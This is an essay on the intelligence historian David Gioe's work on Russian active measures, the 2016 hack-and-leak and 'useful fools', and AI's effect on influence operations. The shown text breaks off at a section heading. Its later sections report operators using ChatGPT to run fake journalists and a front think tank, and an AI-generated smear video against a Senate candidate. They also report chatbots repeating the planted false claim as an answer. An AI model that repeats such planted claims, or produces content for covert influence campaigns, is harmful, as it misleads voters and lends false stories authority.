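# David Gioe on AI-enabled disinformation, hybrid influence operations and national security risk

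## Who David Gioe is and the history he argues from

David V. Gioe is a historian of intelligence and a former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) operations officer. Much of his academic work concerns how states, Russia above all, use their secret services to shape what people in other countries believe. He is best known for a 2018 article on the 2016 US presidential election, which argued that Russian intelligence succeeded by combining hacking and leaking with the old craft of manipulating "useful fools", people who serve a foreign service's purpose without being its recruited agents, and often without knowing it. AI systems that write fluent text and imitate faces and voices have since raised the question of how much of that experience still applies.

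Gioe came to the subject as a practitioner. According to his author profile at The Conversation, he joined the FBI's national security division in 2001, working on economic espionage and later on counterterrorism. He moved to the CIA in 2003 as an analyst, trained for field work, and served several tours as an operations officer in the Middle East and Europe. As a Navy reservist he worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency, and in 2015 he directed human intelligence and counterintelligence for the US task force in the Horn of Africa. He then taught history at the US Military Academy at West Point, where he was also history fellow of the Army Cyber Institute. King's College London's staff page, *David V Gioe*, lists him as British Academy Global Professor in the Department of War Studies from 2021 to 2025 and Visiting Professor of Intelligence and International Security since then. This background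 gives him first-hand knowledge of how intelligence services recruit and run people, but no comparable authority on machine learning or on measuring changes in public opinion.

The professorship came with a research project, which the British Academy describes on its page *Professor David Gioe*. Gioe set out to examine why and how state intelligence services have used new technology, especially social media, to shape the information environment for strategic ends. He proposed to start with how Britain and the United States responded to Soviet disinformation in the Cold War, and to use that history to develop a policy for today. The description has no reference to AI, but it includes the premise of nearly everything he has written on the subject, which is that using disinformation as a weapon is not new.

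### The terms

Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads on purpose, such as a forged letter slipped to a newspaper. A reader who believes the letter and passes it on is spreading misinformation. An influence operation is an organised effort, often covert, to shape what a foreign public or government believes, discusses or does. *Pride of Place* (Gioe, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Jade Helm, a routine military exercise held across Texas and the American west in 2015. Russian operators posing as American social media users spread the theory that the Obama administration meant to use the exercise to round up its opponents, and the governor of Texas later publicly questioned the exercise's purpose.

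Human intelligence, or HUMINT, is intelligence work done through people, mainly by recruiting and running secret sources. One such source was Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence whose reports helped the Americans understand the missiles in Cuba in 1962. Counterintelligence means detecting, blocking or exploiting the operations of foreign services. A routine example is checking whether a rival service has sent a promising volunteer. There is some dispute about how much the term covers. Poteat (2017), in *Counterintelligence, Homeland Security, and Domestic Intelligence*, quotes the official US definition of 1981, which covers protection against espionage, sabotage and assassination but leaves out the security of documents, buildings and communications. *Talking About Counterintelligence Now* (2024) argues for a wider definition, under which counterintelligence is the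 study of how foreign services are organised and behave, and the use of that knowledge. Research into Russian influence methods is part of counterintelligence under this wider definition.

A deepfake is audio, an image or video that AI has made or altered so that a person seems to say or do something they did not, such as a recording in which a candidate appears to admit taking bribes.

### Active measures and the AIDS story

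Soviet officials called their covert operations to influence other countries' politics "active measures". These included forgery, disinformation and the use of front groups. One of the best-known operations spread the story that the United States had created AIDS.

The KGB, the Soviet security service, first planted the story in India. In 1983 an English-language newspaper there printed an article claiming that AIDS came from a secret American experiment and would endanger India. The article mixed this false claim with facts about the disease. Placing stories in the Indian press was a favourite KGB tactic of the period, according to a Cipher Brief account that draws on reporting by *The New York Times*. Readers in Delhi and editors elsewhere had no obvious reason to connect the article with the Soviet Union.

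The KGB then laundered the story, using spies and collaborators to help get it into a succession of other, increasingly credible outlets. Each reprint made the origin harder to see, because an editor could now cite another newspaper.

The KGB wanted the story repeated by western journalists who had no ties to it. Once in general circulation, the story would make truth harder to tell from fiction and feed distrust of western leaders. The historian Thomas Boghardt, quoted by The Cipher Brief, says the Soviets had an intuitive grasp of psychology and looked for strife within a society, and for gaps and ambiguities in the news, that they could exploit. In 1983 doctors were only beginning to understand AIDS, which left a large gap. The trail of reprints is evidence of how widely the story spread, but none of this establishes how many people believed it or whether believing it changed what they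 did.

Disease and race were recurring themes of Soviet disinformation, and *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) traces both to the present. Russian operators returned to race when protests against police violence spread across the United States in May 2020, and China copied the Russian method to blame the US government for the coronavirus. According to the paper, the US government had by then forgotten both the earlier threat and its own experience of countering it.

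In "The Soviet Legacy of Russian Active Measures: New Vodka from Old Stills?" (2020), Gioe, Richard Lovering and Tyler Pachesny examined how much of Russia's present-day practice is inherited and how much is new. In the title, the still is the Soviet apparatus and the vodka is present-day Russian operations. *Pride of Place*, which Gioe wrote the following year with three colleagues from the Army Cyber Institute, also separates the old from the new. It traces Russian interference in American public life back to the fall of the tsars and treats it as a hallmark of the Cold War. The basic method is also old. Foreign services find existing divisions in American society, exploit them and make them worse. The Jade Helm theory, for instance, fed on a suspicion of federal power that the deadly sieges at Ruby Ridge and Waco had deepened in the 1990s.

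Gioe and colleagues see amplification as the new element. Social media platforms spread falsehood on a scale "without historical precedent", and recommendation algorithms steer people towards material that confirms what they already think. Access to the audience also seems to have changed. The KGB needed an Indian newspaper and a string of editors to spread the AIDS story, whereas the operators behind the Jade Helm posts could pose as Americans and address Americans directly.

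*Beyond Propaganda*, an essay on Soviet active measures in Putin's Russia, similarly concludes that the means are up to date, but the ends and ways remain strikingly close to the Soviet ones. If that is right, Cold War countermeasures deserve a second look. LSE's *Soviet Subversion, Disinformation and Propaganda* examines eleven, seven meant to stop Soviet propaganda in the West and four meant to carry accurate information and democratic messages to the Soviet Union and beyond. Any that relied on warning editors would need to be adapted for a medium that has none.

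The Jade Helm case is also weaker support than Gioe and his co-authors suggest. They write that the Russian measures "worked" and treat the episode as a proof of concept for 2016. But by their own account, the suspicion already existed and state officials humoured the theory instead of quashing it, so its spread doesn't show how much the Russian accounts added.

### Evolution or revolution?

Gioe tests the argument from continuity more formally in *Intelligence in the Cyber Era* (2020), written with Goodman and Stevens, two colleagues at King's. They ask whether computer networks have transformed intelligence work the way they have transformed everyday life, and conclude that the cyber era has brought a technological revolution but not an intelligence revolution.

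They complain, with some justification, that writers on intelligence often use the word "revolution" but rarely define it. Their own definition adapts three criteria from the political scientist Lucas Kello. An intelligence revolution would rapidly change the nature and practice of the work, disrupt the whole system, and reorder the intelligence capabilities of states. They find no such rapid change in the work. They accept that technology has transformed it over time, but not that the technology was immediately disruptive. They see some rebalancing among states, but no case of a first-tier power losing its place to a rival solely because the rival made better use of cyber.

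Much of the paper's support is historical. It covers five waves of technology: radio, aircraft and satellite reconnaissance, programmable computers, electro-optics (lasers, solid-state devices and fibre-optic cable) and the internet. Four come from a list by David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and the paper adds reconnaissance. It finds that intelligence services mostly absorbed each new technology into their existing work. Within months of the outbreak of war in 1914, British naval intelligence had reorganised itself to intercept and read German wireless traffic. Satellites later photographed places that no spy could reach, but analysts put the pictures through the same cycle as other intelligence, in which policymakers set requirements and the services collect, analyse and report. During the Cuban missile crisis, the photographs were most useful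 in combination with what Penkovsky had disclosed.

Soviet services adopted new technology quickly too. In the 1980s the KGB recruited a German hacker, Markus Hess, to break into American military networks. In the same decade Soviet operatives intercepted electric typewriters on their way to the US embassy in Moscow and fitted them with transmitters. For about two years they could read what staff typed on sixteen machines before it was encrypted.

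The theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management, disclosed in 2015, is the hardest case for the thesis. It may have exposed nearly 22 million current and former federal employees, including much of the intelligence workforce. Gioe and colleagues link it to Chinese cyber operations and concede that such an operation was almost inconceivable before digital networks. They still class it as a new version of an established practice, because the reasons for collecting secrets have not changed. The Anglo-American tunnel under Berlin in the 1950s yielded about half a million telephone calls in just under a year, while the US National Security Agency was collecting 200 million text messages a day in 2011, according to press reports. But they argue that volume is a poor measure of value, and that a single well-placed source who stays in place and can answer questions may still be worth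 more than a huge number of files.

The argument that cyber has not revolutionised intelligence may be too easy to win. The authors define the core of intelligence as obtaining, without detection, what an adversary wants to keep secret, so as to reduce uncertainty for decision-makers. That definition is so general that almost no invention could overturn the activity it describes. Their third criterion is also demanding, since a state that rose through cyber together with anything else would not count. They acknowledge that law and political oversight may have slowed what would otherwise have been a revolution in Britain and America, and that authoritarian states have shown no such restraint. Their last sentence is "Perhaps the revolution in intelligence is yet to come."

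The article's finding that intelligence has evolved also does not settle whether influence operations have. The article is about how services collect and analyse information, and it mentions Russian influence in 2016 only in passing. Intelligence reports go to a small number of officials, for whom one good source can outweigh a large amount of data. An influence operation may aim at millions of people, so a change of scale could matter much more.

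### What he has published on AI

Gioe has not written much about AI, and the main items are three co-authored articles. *Intelligence in the Cyber Era* has a few pages on AI as an aid to analysts. It reports that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency planned, by the end of 2018, to apply AI and automation to every image it took in. It warns that machines find correlations while people supply an understanding of causes, that automated analysis produces false alarms which take labour to check, and that algorithms can reinforce the biases built into them. It recommends combining analysts with algorithms. The passage is about analysing data that an intelligence service already holds, not about creating false content.

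*Pride of Place*, from November 2021, deals with false content in a single paragraph. It names generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fakes and a second tries to spot them, as a source of deepfakes. It also mentions data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a system learns from. It argues that the platforms' filters and bans are reactive and take no account of such techniques. Gioe wrote the third article, "Smart new world", with Tony Manganello. It appeared online on 21 October 2025 and considers how digital advances affect clandestine human intelligence.

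His recent media work covers Russia and western intelligence rather than AI. His profile at the King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence (KCSI) lists four items from September and October 2026: an article in *Foreign Policy* on western signals to Russia, a piece for *The Dispatch* on conspiracy charges against men accused of working for Russia, one for the think tank CEPA on Russian anger at Britain, and a Polish television interview on whether western intelligence cooperation can survive Trump. The Motivational Speakers Agency offers him as a speaker on intelligence, geopolitical risk, cyber strategy and global security trends, but lists no talk on AI. Each of the three articles has at least one co-author, so they can't establish what Gioe alone thinks about AI.

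## Russian hybrid intelligence and the useful fools of 2016

In May 2018, while the special counsel Robert Mueller was still investigating the American election, Gioe (2018) tried to explain in *Cyber operations and useful fools* why Russian intelligence had recently done so well at influencing votes in democracies. He argued that Russian services now combine their traditional skill in manipulating people who are not their agents with hacking and phishing, which give them stolen material to use as a weapon. In his view, the two methods achieve more together than they would separately, so democracies and NATO members should expect to face the combination more often.

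Gioe calls this mixture Russian hybrid intelligence and presents it as an updated version of what the Soviets called "complex active measures". He wrote this article alone, unlike those that touch on AI. Others had already made parts of the argument. According to Newsweek's *Trump Russia Scandal Shows How Moscow Is Still Trying To Turn Americans* (2017), the outcry over hackers and bots had obscured Russia's use of traditional espionage against the Trump campaign. Treverton and Chen (2017), in *Hybrid Threats*, thought the new element was the virtual realm, where a state could steal discrediting information, release it at a chosen moment and spread propaganda cheaply. Gioe adds the claim that traditional espionage and the new digital tools strengthen each other.

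### Who counts as a useful fool

A useful fool, unlike an agent, has not been recruited. For Gioe, recruitment means formally agreeing to enter a clandestine relationship with a foreign service, which amounts to changing sides. Consulting or talking through a back channel doesn't count. The CIA treats a person as either an agent or not, while Russian officers, he writes, work along a spectrum and care less about what to call a contact as long as he supplies what they want. Just Security's *Is Trump a Russian Agent* also contrasts Russian and American practice, and notes that the FBI uses "agent" for its own officers while the CIA keeps the word for the foreigners who spy for it. These different uses of the word probably added confusion to the American argument over who was a Russian agent.

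A witting agent of influence, by contrast, knows which government he is working for and tries to shape opinion on its behalf. In 2023 American prosecutors accused several US citizens of knowingly conspiring with Russian intelligence officers. According to the Justice Department's *US Citizens and Russian Intelligence Officers Charged*, the case also involved secretly funding and directing candidates for local office. A Florida jury later convicted three of the Americans of conspiring to act as Russian agents but acquitted them of acting as agents, so the distinction can be hard to draw even after a full trial.

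A fake online persona differs from a useful fool because there is no real person to manipulate. Russian military intelligence officers wrote as "Guccifer 2.0", a persona that claimed in 2016 to be a lone Romanian hacker.

Leventhal, in *Useful Idiots et Fellow Travelers*, draws on long experience as the US official responsible for countering disinformation. He insists that officials must distinguish carefully between agents, sympathisers, useful idiots and fellow travellers if they want to be believed. This is good advice, especially since "useful fool" is also an insult.

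Gioe's Soviet-era examples of useful fools are the many Americans who repeated KGB conspiracy theories, such as the AIDS story or the claim that Americans adopting children in South America wanted the children's organs. For 2016, he follows the Russian contacts of three men around the Trump campaign: Carter Page, an energy consultant who advised on foreign policy; George Papadopoulos, another foreign policy adviser; and Michael Flynn, a retired general whom Russians had paid $45,000 to speak in Moscow.

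Page's case shows most clearly how an intelligence service can use someone without recruiting him. In 2013 an officer of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, met Page at an energy conference in New York, and Page gave him documents about the energy business. The FBI recorded the officer telling a colleague that he planned to promise Page favours, take the documents and then drop him. By not trying to recruit Page, the officer avoided the risk that Page would report the offer. Page has said that he passed on only basic information to a man he took for a diplomat. In The American Interest's *Carter Page Useful Idiot* (2018), a writer who had followed Russia for four decades called Page "a bit of a naif" and put him among the earnest Westerners who thought they could settle any difference with Moscow by meeting the Russians halfway.

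The Papadopoulos case is less clear. In the spring of 2016 he met Joseph Mifsud, a Maltese professor who claimed ties to the Russian government and offered "dirt" on Hillary Clinton. Mifsud then arranged for him to meet a woman who claimed to be Vladimir Putin's niece, as the Center for Public Integrity's *The Trump Team's Persistent Lying About Russia Creates Counterintelligence Challenge* recounts. Gioe notes that Putin has no biological niece. Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee called Mifsud a cut-out, meaning an intermediary who conceals an intelligence service's involvement. But no one has presented evidence for that, according to RealClearInvestigations' *The Maltese Phantom of Russiagate* (2018), and Mifsud's closest public ties were to western governments and institutions. If Mifsud was not working for Moscow, Papadopoulos may not have been a useful fool at all.

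### How the 2016 operation worked

Mueller's report, which the Justice Department released in April 2019, almost a year after Gioe's article, describes the sequence in detail. In March 2016 officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, sent people working for the Clinton campaign hundreds of phishing emails, which trick recipients into giving up their passwords. One gave the officers access to the account of the campaign's chairman, John Podesta. In April they used a password stolen from an employee to enter the network of the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee. Six days later they moved from there into the network of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the party nationally, and in late May they began copying thousands of emails from its mail server.

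This stage depended on hackers and on people making mistakes. Someone who types a password into a fake login page is the victim of a theft, and calling that person a useful fool would extend the term to almost anyone with an email account.

The GRU first tried to publish the material itself. On 8 June it launched a website, DCLeaks, which posed as the work of American activists. On 14 June the DNC announced the break-in and blamed Russia. The next day Guccifer 2.0 appeared and claimed responsibility. A week later WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents, wrote to Guccifer 2.0 asking for new material and promising "a much higher impact than what you are doing".

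The promise came true on 22 July, three days before the Democratic convention, when WikiLeaks released more than 20,000 emails and other documents from the DNC. Some showed party officials favouring Clinton over her rival Bernie Sanders, and the party's chair announced her resignation within two days. On 7 October *The Washington Post* published a recording of Trump boasting about groping women. Less than an hour later WikiLeaks released the first of Podesta's emails, and it had published 33 batches by the day before the election.

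At this point the operation needed people outside the service. Reporters picked out the embarrassing emails and published them through news outlets that many voters trusted. The KGB had needed the same kind of help to spread its invented AIDS story, which a careful editor might have rejected. The Democratic emails were largely genuine, so an editor who checked them had a reason to publish.

Thomas Rid, then a professor in the King's department that Gioe later joined, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in March 2017 that three kinds of "unwitting agent" stood out in 2016. In the journalist Seth Hettena's summary, WikiLeaks came first. Rid's other two were Twitter and the journalists who covered the leaks eagerly but neglected their origin.

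Sources disagree about whether WikiLeaks knew it was helping Russia. The Senate committee concluded in August 2020 that it very likely knew it was assisting a Russian intelligence effort. The Hudson Institute's *From Russia with Chaos* suggests that WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange may have been sincere in denying a Russian source, because he was more useful to Moscow if he thought he was acting independently. The definition of a useful fool can cover either case, since it requires only that the person was not recruited. But if the committee is right, "fool" is the wrong word, because WikiLeaks knew whom it was helping and had its own reasons for wanting to damage Clinton.

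In a separate campaign on social media, the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, posted as invented Americans. Facebook found 470 of its accounts and estimated that their posts had reached as many as 126 million people. Twitter found 3,814 accounts. The agency spent about $100,000 on Facebook advertisements, and the Senate committee found that more than 66 per cent of them contained a term related to race. Gioe puts Russian spending on Facebook and Twitter advertising together at about $300,000, but adds that the cost to Russia may be higher if it includes the American sanctions that followed.

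This campaign relied mainly on fake personas and used no stolen emails, but it still found some useful fools. The trolls approached Trump campaign staff, who could not imagine that Russians might try to enlist them, according to the Benton Institute's *How Russian Trolls Crept Into the Trump Campaign's Facebook Messages*. Mueller found no evidence that any campaign official understood that the requests came from foreigners.

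The sequence supports Gioe's general idea better than his choice of people. The hack and leak depended on WikiLeaks and the press, but it would have worked without Page, Papadopoulos or Flynn. Mueller did not establish that anyone in the campaign conspired with the Russian government, and the Hudson Institute piece suggests why Moscow might not have wanted a conspiracy: its influence operations are "almost always a matter of facilitation rather than subordination".

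### Did the combination make the difference?

Gioe's claim about the combination looks right as an account of how stolen documents win attention, though the DNC break-in is only a rough test of it. CrowdStrike, the security company that investigated the break-in, found that a second group of Russian hackers had been in the DNC's network since the summer of 2015. That group seems to have read what it found and released none of it, and this ordinary espionage had no effect on the public. When the GRU published stolen material under its own invented names, it got some press coverage, but far less than WikiLeaks got a few weeks later.

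In May 2017, two days before the French presidential run-off, hackers put emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign online. The intelligence scholar Kevin Riehle, in *Information Power and Russia's National Security Objectives*, includes the leak among the operations that investigators have traced to Russia. The French electoral commission asked the media not to publish the contents, most complied, and Macron won with 66 per cent of the vote. He was already far ahead, so the leak may have failed for other reasons, but its failure is roughly what one would expect if stolen material needs willing people to spread it.

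The best evidence on whether the Russian operation changed votes, rather than just winning attention, concerns the trolls. In a 2023 *Nature Communications* paper, Gregory Eady and colleagues used a survey of nearly 1,500 American Twitter users, whom the polling company YouGov had questioned more than once during 2016. They linked each person's answers to their Twitter feed and counted the posts from Russian accounts that could have appeared there. They then tested whether exposure was related to changes in political attitudes, polarisation or voting.

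They found no meaningful relationship. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans, who were presumably already inclined to vote for Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. A survey of this size can't exclude a very small effect, which could have mattered because fewer than 80,000 votes across three states decided the election. Still, the results make it unlikely that Russian trolls on Twitter changed many minds.

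But the study does not measure exposure to the hack and leak. It counts exposure to posts from Russian accounts on one platform, whereas most voters learned about the emails from American newspapers, television and politicians. A newspaper's tweet about Podesta's emails would count as domestic news, a category far larger than the Russian one. There is also no obvious comparison group of voters who missed the coverage. Eady and colleagues warn against concluding that other parts of the Russian campaign had no effect.

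Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, argued in *Cyberwar* (2018) that the leaks probably helped elect Trump. She inferred this from the timing of news coverage, the debate questions and movements in the polls, without measuring the effect directly. There is therefore good evidence for the "success" that Gioe attributes to Russian intelligence in the sense that the leaks dominated the news and embarrassed a candidate, but no proof that they changed the result.

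The operation succeeded, but it was also exposed. The Russian operators left more clues than ever before, according to the *Active Measures Primer*, and Mueller was able to charge twelve GRU officers by name. *Ignorance, indifference, or incompetence* (Riehle, 2024) examines why Russian covert actions are so easy to unmask. In 2016, though, exposure did little to stop the operation. The DNC had blamed Russia five weeks before WikiLeaks published the committee's emails, and the US government did so on the day the Podesta releases began. Reporters covered the emails anyway. They could serve the GRU's purpose even if they knew the source, as long as they thought the contents were news.

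### The word "hybrid"

Riehle objects to the label "hybrid warfare", which he finds vague. Russia never applies it to its own actions, and Russian writers use it only for what western powers, especially the United States, supposedly do to Russia. He adds that using all the instruments of national power together is not new or unique to Russia, although a centralised, authoritarian government can coordinate them more easily.

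The objection about Russian vocabulary does little to weaken Gioe's argument, because he doesn't claim that Russian officers speak of "hybrid intelligence". He uses the term himself for a particular pairing, and it covers much less than "hybrid warfare", which includes armies and trade as well as spies. The objection about novelty is stronger. Riehle himself thinks that operations like DCLeaks closely resemble Soviet active measures, and the Soviets also stole documents and released them selectively. The new element in 2016 was that officers could take a party's entire correspondence without leaving Russia and publish it within weeks.

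### Useful fools after 2016

Gioe expected more operations of this kind. Russia has kept trying to influence American politics, but not always with both halves of the hybrid. According to a US intelligence assessment reported by The Daily Beast, in 2020 Russian spies used prominent Americans in politics and the media to launder disinformation, and Russian trolls worked through "unwitting third-country nationals" in Ghana, Mexico and Nigeria. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Justice Department's Russia Indictment Reminds Look Beyond Online Influence* concerns Aleksandr Ionov, a Russian whom prosecutors charged in 2022 with running American political groups for the FSB, Russia's security service. His work may have complemented a larger campaign that he didn't know about. If so, someone can knowingly manipulate others and still be a useful fool.

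Tenet Media is a good test of the concept. In September 2024 American prosecutors accused two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, of secretly channelling nearly $10 million to a company in Tennessee, which journalists soon identified as Tenet. Tenet paid well-known right-wing commentators to make videos. One contract offered $400,000 a month plus a signing bonus of $100,000. The money supposedly came from a rich European investor named Eduard Grigoriann, but the prosecutors said the Russians had invented him. When one commentator wanted to know more about him, the company supplied a false profile.

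If the prosecutors are right, the commentators closely fit Gioe's category of useful fools, because they served a Russian purpose without being recruited or knowing who was paying. Several have described themselves as victims. According to the indictment, the company's founders privately called their backers "the Russians", which would make them witting helpers. Grigoriann was a fake persona. An investigator would need to distinguish these roles to understand how the scheme worked.

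But Tenet was not hybrid intelligence in Gioe's sense. The indictment describes no hacking or stolen documents, so Russia used money where it had used stolen emails in 2016. The return also looks poor, since the company's nearly 2,000 videos drew about 16 million views on YouTube, or some 8,000 per video, at a cost of roughly 60 cents a view. It is also unclear how much the money changed what the commentators said, because they already held views that suited Moscow.

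In Europe, attacks attributed to Russia have grown in number and severity since 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Hybrid Warfare Activities in Europe* (2026). They include sabotage, assassinations and airspace violations, along with political interference and cyberattacks. This bears out Gioe's general warning that democracies would face more trouble from Russia, but much of this activity is "hybrid" only in the loose sense that Riehle dislikes.

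Gioe's recent writing has followed the same shift towards violence. Judging by the summary from KCSI, his *Dispatch* article of 23 September 2026, "From Russia With Impunity", concerns the indictment of five suspected operatives, which Manhattan prosecutors had unsealed a week earlier. NPR's *DOJ charges Russian agents with plotting attacks, including in US* (2026) reports that the alleged plots included the murder for hire of at least one prominent dissident in the United States, and that the network also attacked civilian and military targets in European countries allied with Ukraine. *US prosecutors charge five with plot to kill Russian dissident in DC* (Ruberry, 2026) reports the allegation that the Kremlin controlled this "global assassination network".

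The day before, in *Foreign Policy*, Gioe had argued that the West was still sending Russia the wrong signals more than four years after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *Russia's Rage Fixes on the British*, Gioe and Timtchenko (2026) give Britain as an example of a government whose signals have had an effect. In August, after Ukraine used British-supplied drones for attacks inside Russia, Moscow warned that it could strike British military targets. Yet Britain had been helping Ukraine with long-range strikes since May 2023, when it became the first country to supply Storm Shadow cruise missiles. In their view, Moscow's anger had grown because Britain, by repeatedly being the first to break a taboo on military aid, had encouraged more cautious European states to follow, and because Ukrainian strikes were now leading Russians at home to question the war.

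They also point to an older distrust of Britain, which many of Russia's rulers learned as Soviet security officers. But they say Putin also has an immediate aim, which is to separate Ukraine from its supporters. If they are right, the threats are also an attempt at influence, though Russia makes them openly and addresses them to governments.

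## How AI-generated content and automation change influence operations

Writers on cybersecurity commonly divide cyberspace into three layers. The physical layer consists of cables and machines, the logical layer of the software and protocols that move data between them, and the social layer of the network's users and their beliefs and habits. In "Rebalancing Cybersecurity Imperatives: Patching the Social Layer" (2019), Gioe, Goodman and Wanless argue that the social layer is the most vulnerable and that governments urgently need to pay it more attention.

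They blame the neglect partly on technical success. Security specialists concentrate on the physical and logical layers, and people have come to confuse reliable transmission with reliable information. The padlock in a web browser, for example, shows that a connection is encrypted, but that connection can carry a false story as safely as a true one. In 2016 the trolls in St Petersburg opened Facebook accounts and posted on a network that was working as designed, so they did not need to break in.

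The word "patching" comes from software, where a company repairs a flaw by sending the same code to every machine. Gioe and his co-authors want governments to adopt a broader idea of cybersecurity, and they recommend ways to help civil society secure itself. The metaphor may help to interest security officials in the problem, but it makes the problem sound easier to fix than it is. Nobody can send the same repair to every citizen, and society needs the supposed flaw, a readiness to believe what other people say, to function.

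Dobrowolski, Gioe and Wanless (2020) concluded in *How Threat Actors are Manipulating the British Information Environment* that the UK needed to update its regulatory approach to respond to emerging threats. A parliamentary committee has since published *Disinformation diplomacy*, a report that covers media literacy as well as social media companies and domestic legislation. The committee agrees with Gioe that the threat is not new.

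### What Gioe has said about AI

Gioe has written briefly about AI-generated content, with co-authors. *Pride of Place*, from November 2021, has a paragraph on deepfakes and data poisoning. Grey Dynamics' *AI-Driven Cyber Espionage*, which surveys events up to March 2025, cites what it calls a recent article by Gioe, Robin Brinkworth and Marina Miron. According to the survey, the three suggest that the most effective defence may combine human and technological measures.

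Anna Knight, who wrote the survey, also works at the Cambridge Security Initiative, where Gioe is Director of Studies, so she is probably well informed. But she gives the article only one sentence, in a passage about phishing and deepfakes that trick employees into handing over money or information. These are quite different from mass propaganda. The suggestion does fit the 2019 argument, since a defence made only of software would leave out the social layer.

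King's College London also lists *Great Power Cyber Competition* (2024), a book on "competing and winning in the information environment" that Gioe edited with Margaret Smith. Each chapter reflects the views of whoever wrote it, so the book as a whole is not evidence of what Gioe thinks about AI.

AI might change influence operations in several ways that Gioe does not distinguish in his statements. It could make content cheaper to produce in bulk, make forgeries more convincing, tailor arguments to individuals, or give someone caught on a real recording a reason to call it fake. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

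### Cheaper volume

In 2016 the Internet Research Agency had to pay people to pose as Americans online. A language model can now do much of that work, and software can run many accounts at once. *Beyond Spam Bots* (NATO StratCom COE, 2026) describes AI systems that adopt personas, mimic human behaviour and join real conversations, whereas older bots posted crude spam.

In *Generative Propaganda*, Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied how AI changed DCWeekly, a fake American news site run as part of a Russian operation. After the site began using an OpenAI model to rewrite other outlets' articles in 2023, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. AI therefore raised output without an obvious loss of quality, but these findings do not show that more people read the site.

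Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 are better evidence of what volume achieves. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes how Iranian and Russian operators used ChatGPT before the company banned their accounts. The Iranians invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and prepare pitches to editors, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

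Besides placing articles, the same operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. Across the campaigns it investigated, OpenAI also found that those that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Even so, many of the Iranian articles got little reaction, and an outlet's follower count is a poor measure of how many people read a particular article.

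The Russian operation depended even less on volume. It ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, behind an invented leader named Mia Clark. The centre claimed to study the region's Indian diaspora, but the operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation. It hired local researchers, who produced most of what it published and apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors.

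They also made some fakes with AI, and a few spread. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released an audio clip in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it.

For their furthest-reaching trick, they say they posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded some schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring entry to people who professed support for Bandera. The KGB's AIDS story had spread in much the same way.

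OpenAI rates the impact of influence campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Iranian operation a 4 and the Russian one a 5, the first time it had reported campaigns with such a high impact, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026). The scores reflect how far the material spread beyond the operators' own accounts, into mainstream outlets and then into fact checks and official denials. They don't measure how many people believed it or how much of the impact came from AI. The scores also call for some caution because the operators claimed credit, in reports to their superiors, for events they had not caused, though OpenAI did investigate the impact itself.

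### Better forgery

Russian intelligence had to steal the emails that embarrassed the Democrats in 2016. With AI, an operator can instead invent a witness to something that never happened, without finding an actor. Such a forgery could replace stolen documents in the hybrid operations Gioe describes, but a careful editor may check it and reject it, so it is best suited to channels that have no editor.

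On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The speaker in the video, which was probably AI-generated, said he was a former student of Talarico. The video had more than 850,000 views within a day, before X suspended the account. By 21 October, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) had reported that the man the speaker claimed to be said he was not the person in the video. The network analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers. The group had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, in the previous election cycle.

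Chatbots then spread the claim to a second audience. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overview, which puts a generated answer above search results, all repeated the false claim. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that AI is now used to distribute propaganda as well as produce it, because a chatbot gives a planted claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post".

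Brandt attributes this to a data void, the gap that exists when a claim is so new that no reliable source has written about it. A test from two months earlier supports this explanation. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked several popular chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June. All of them corrected the false premise. By then they could draw on plenty of reporting, whereas the Talarico video was less than a day old.

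If this is right, the danger is greatest in the first hours after a story appears, which could matter a great deal just before an election. But it's unclear whether Storm-1516 deliberately targeted chatbots or just benefited from them. There is also no count of how many voters asked chatbots about Talarico and saw a false answer.

The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

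### Tailored persuasion

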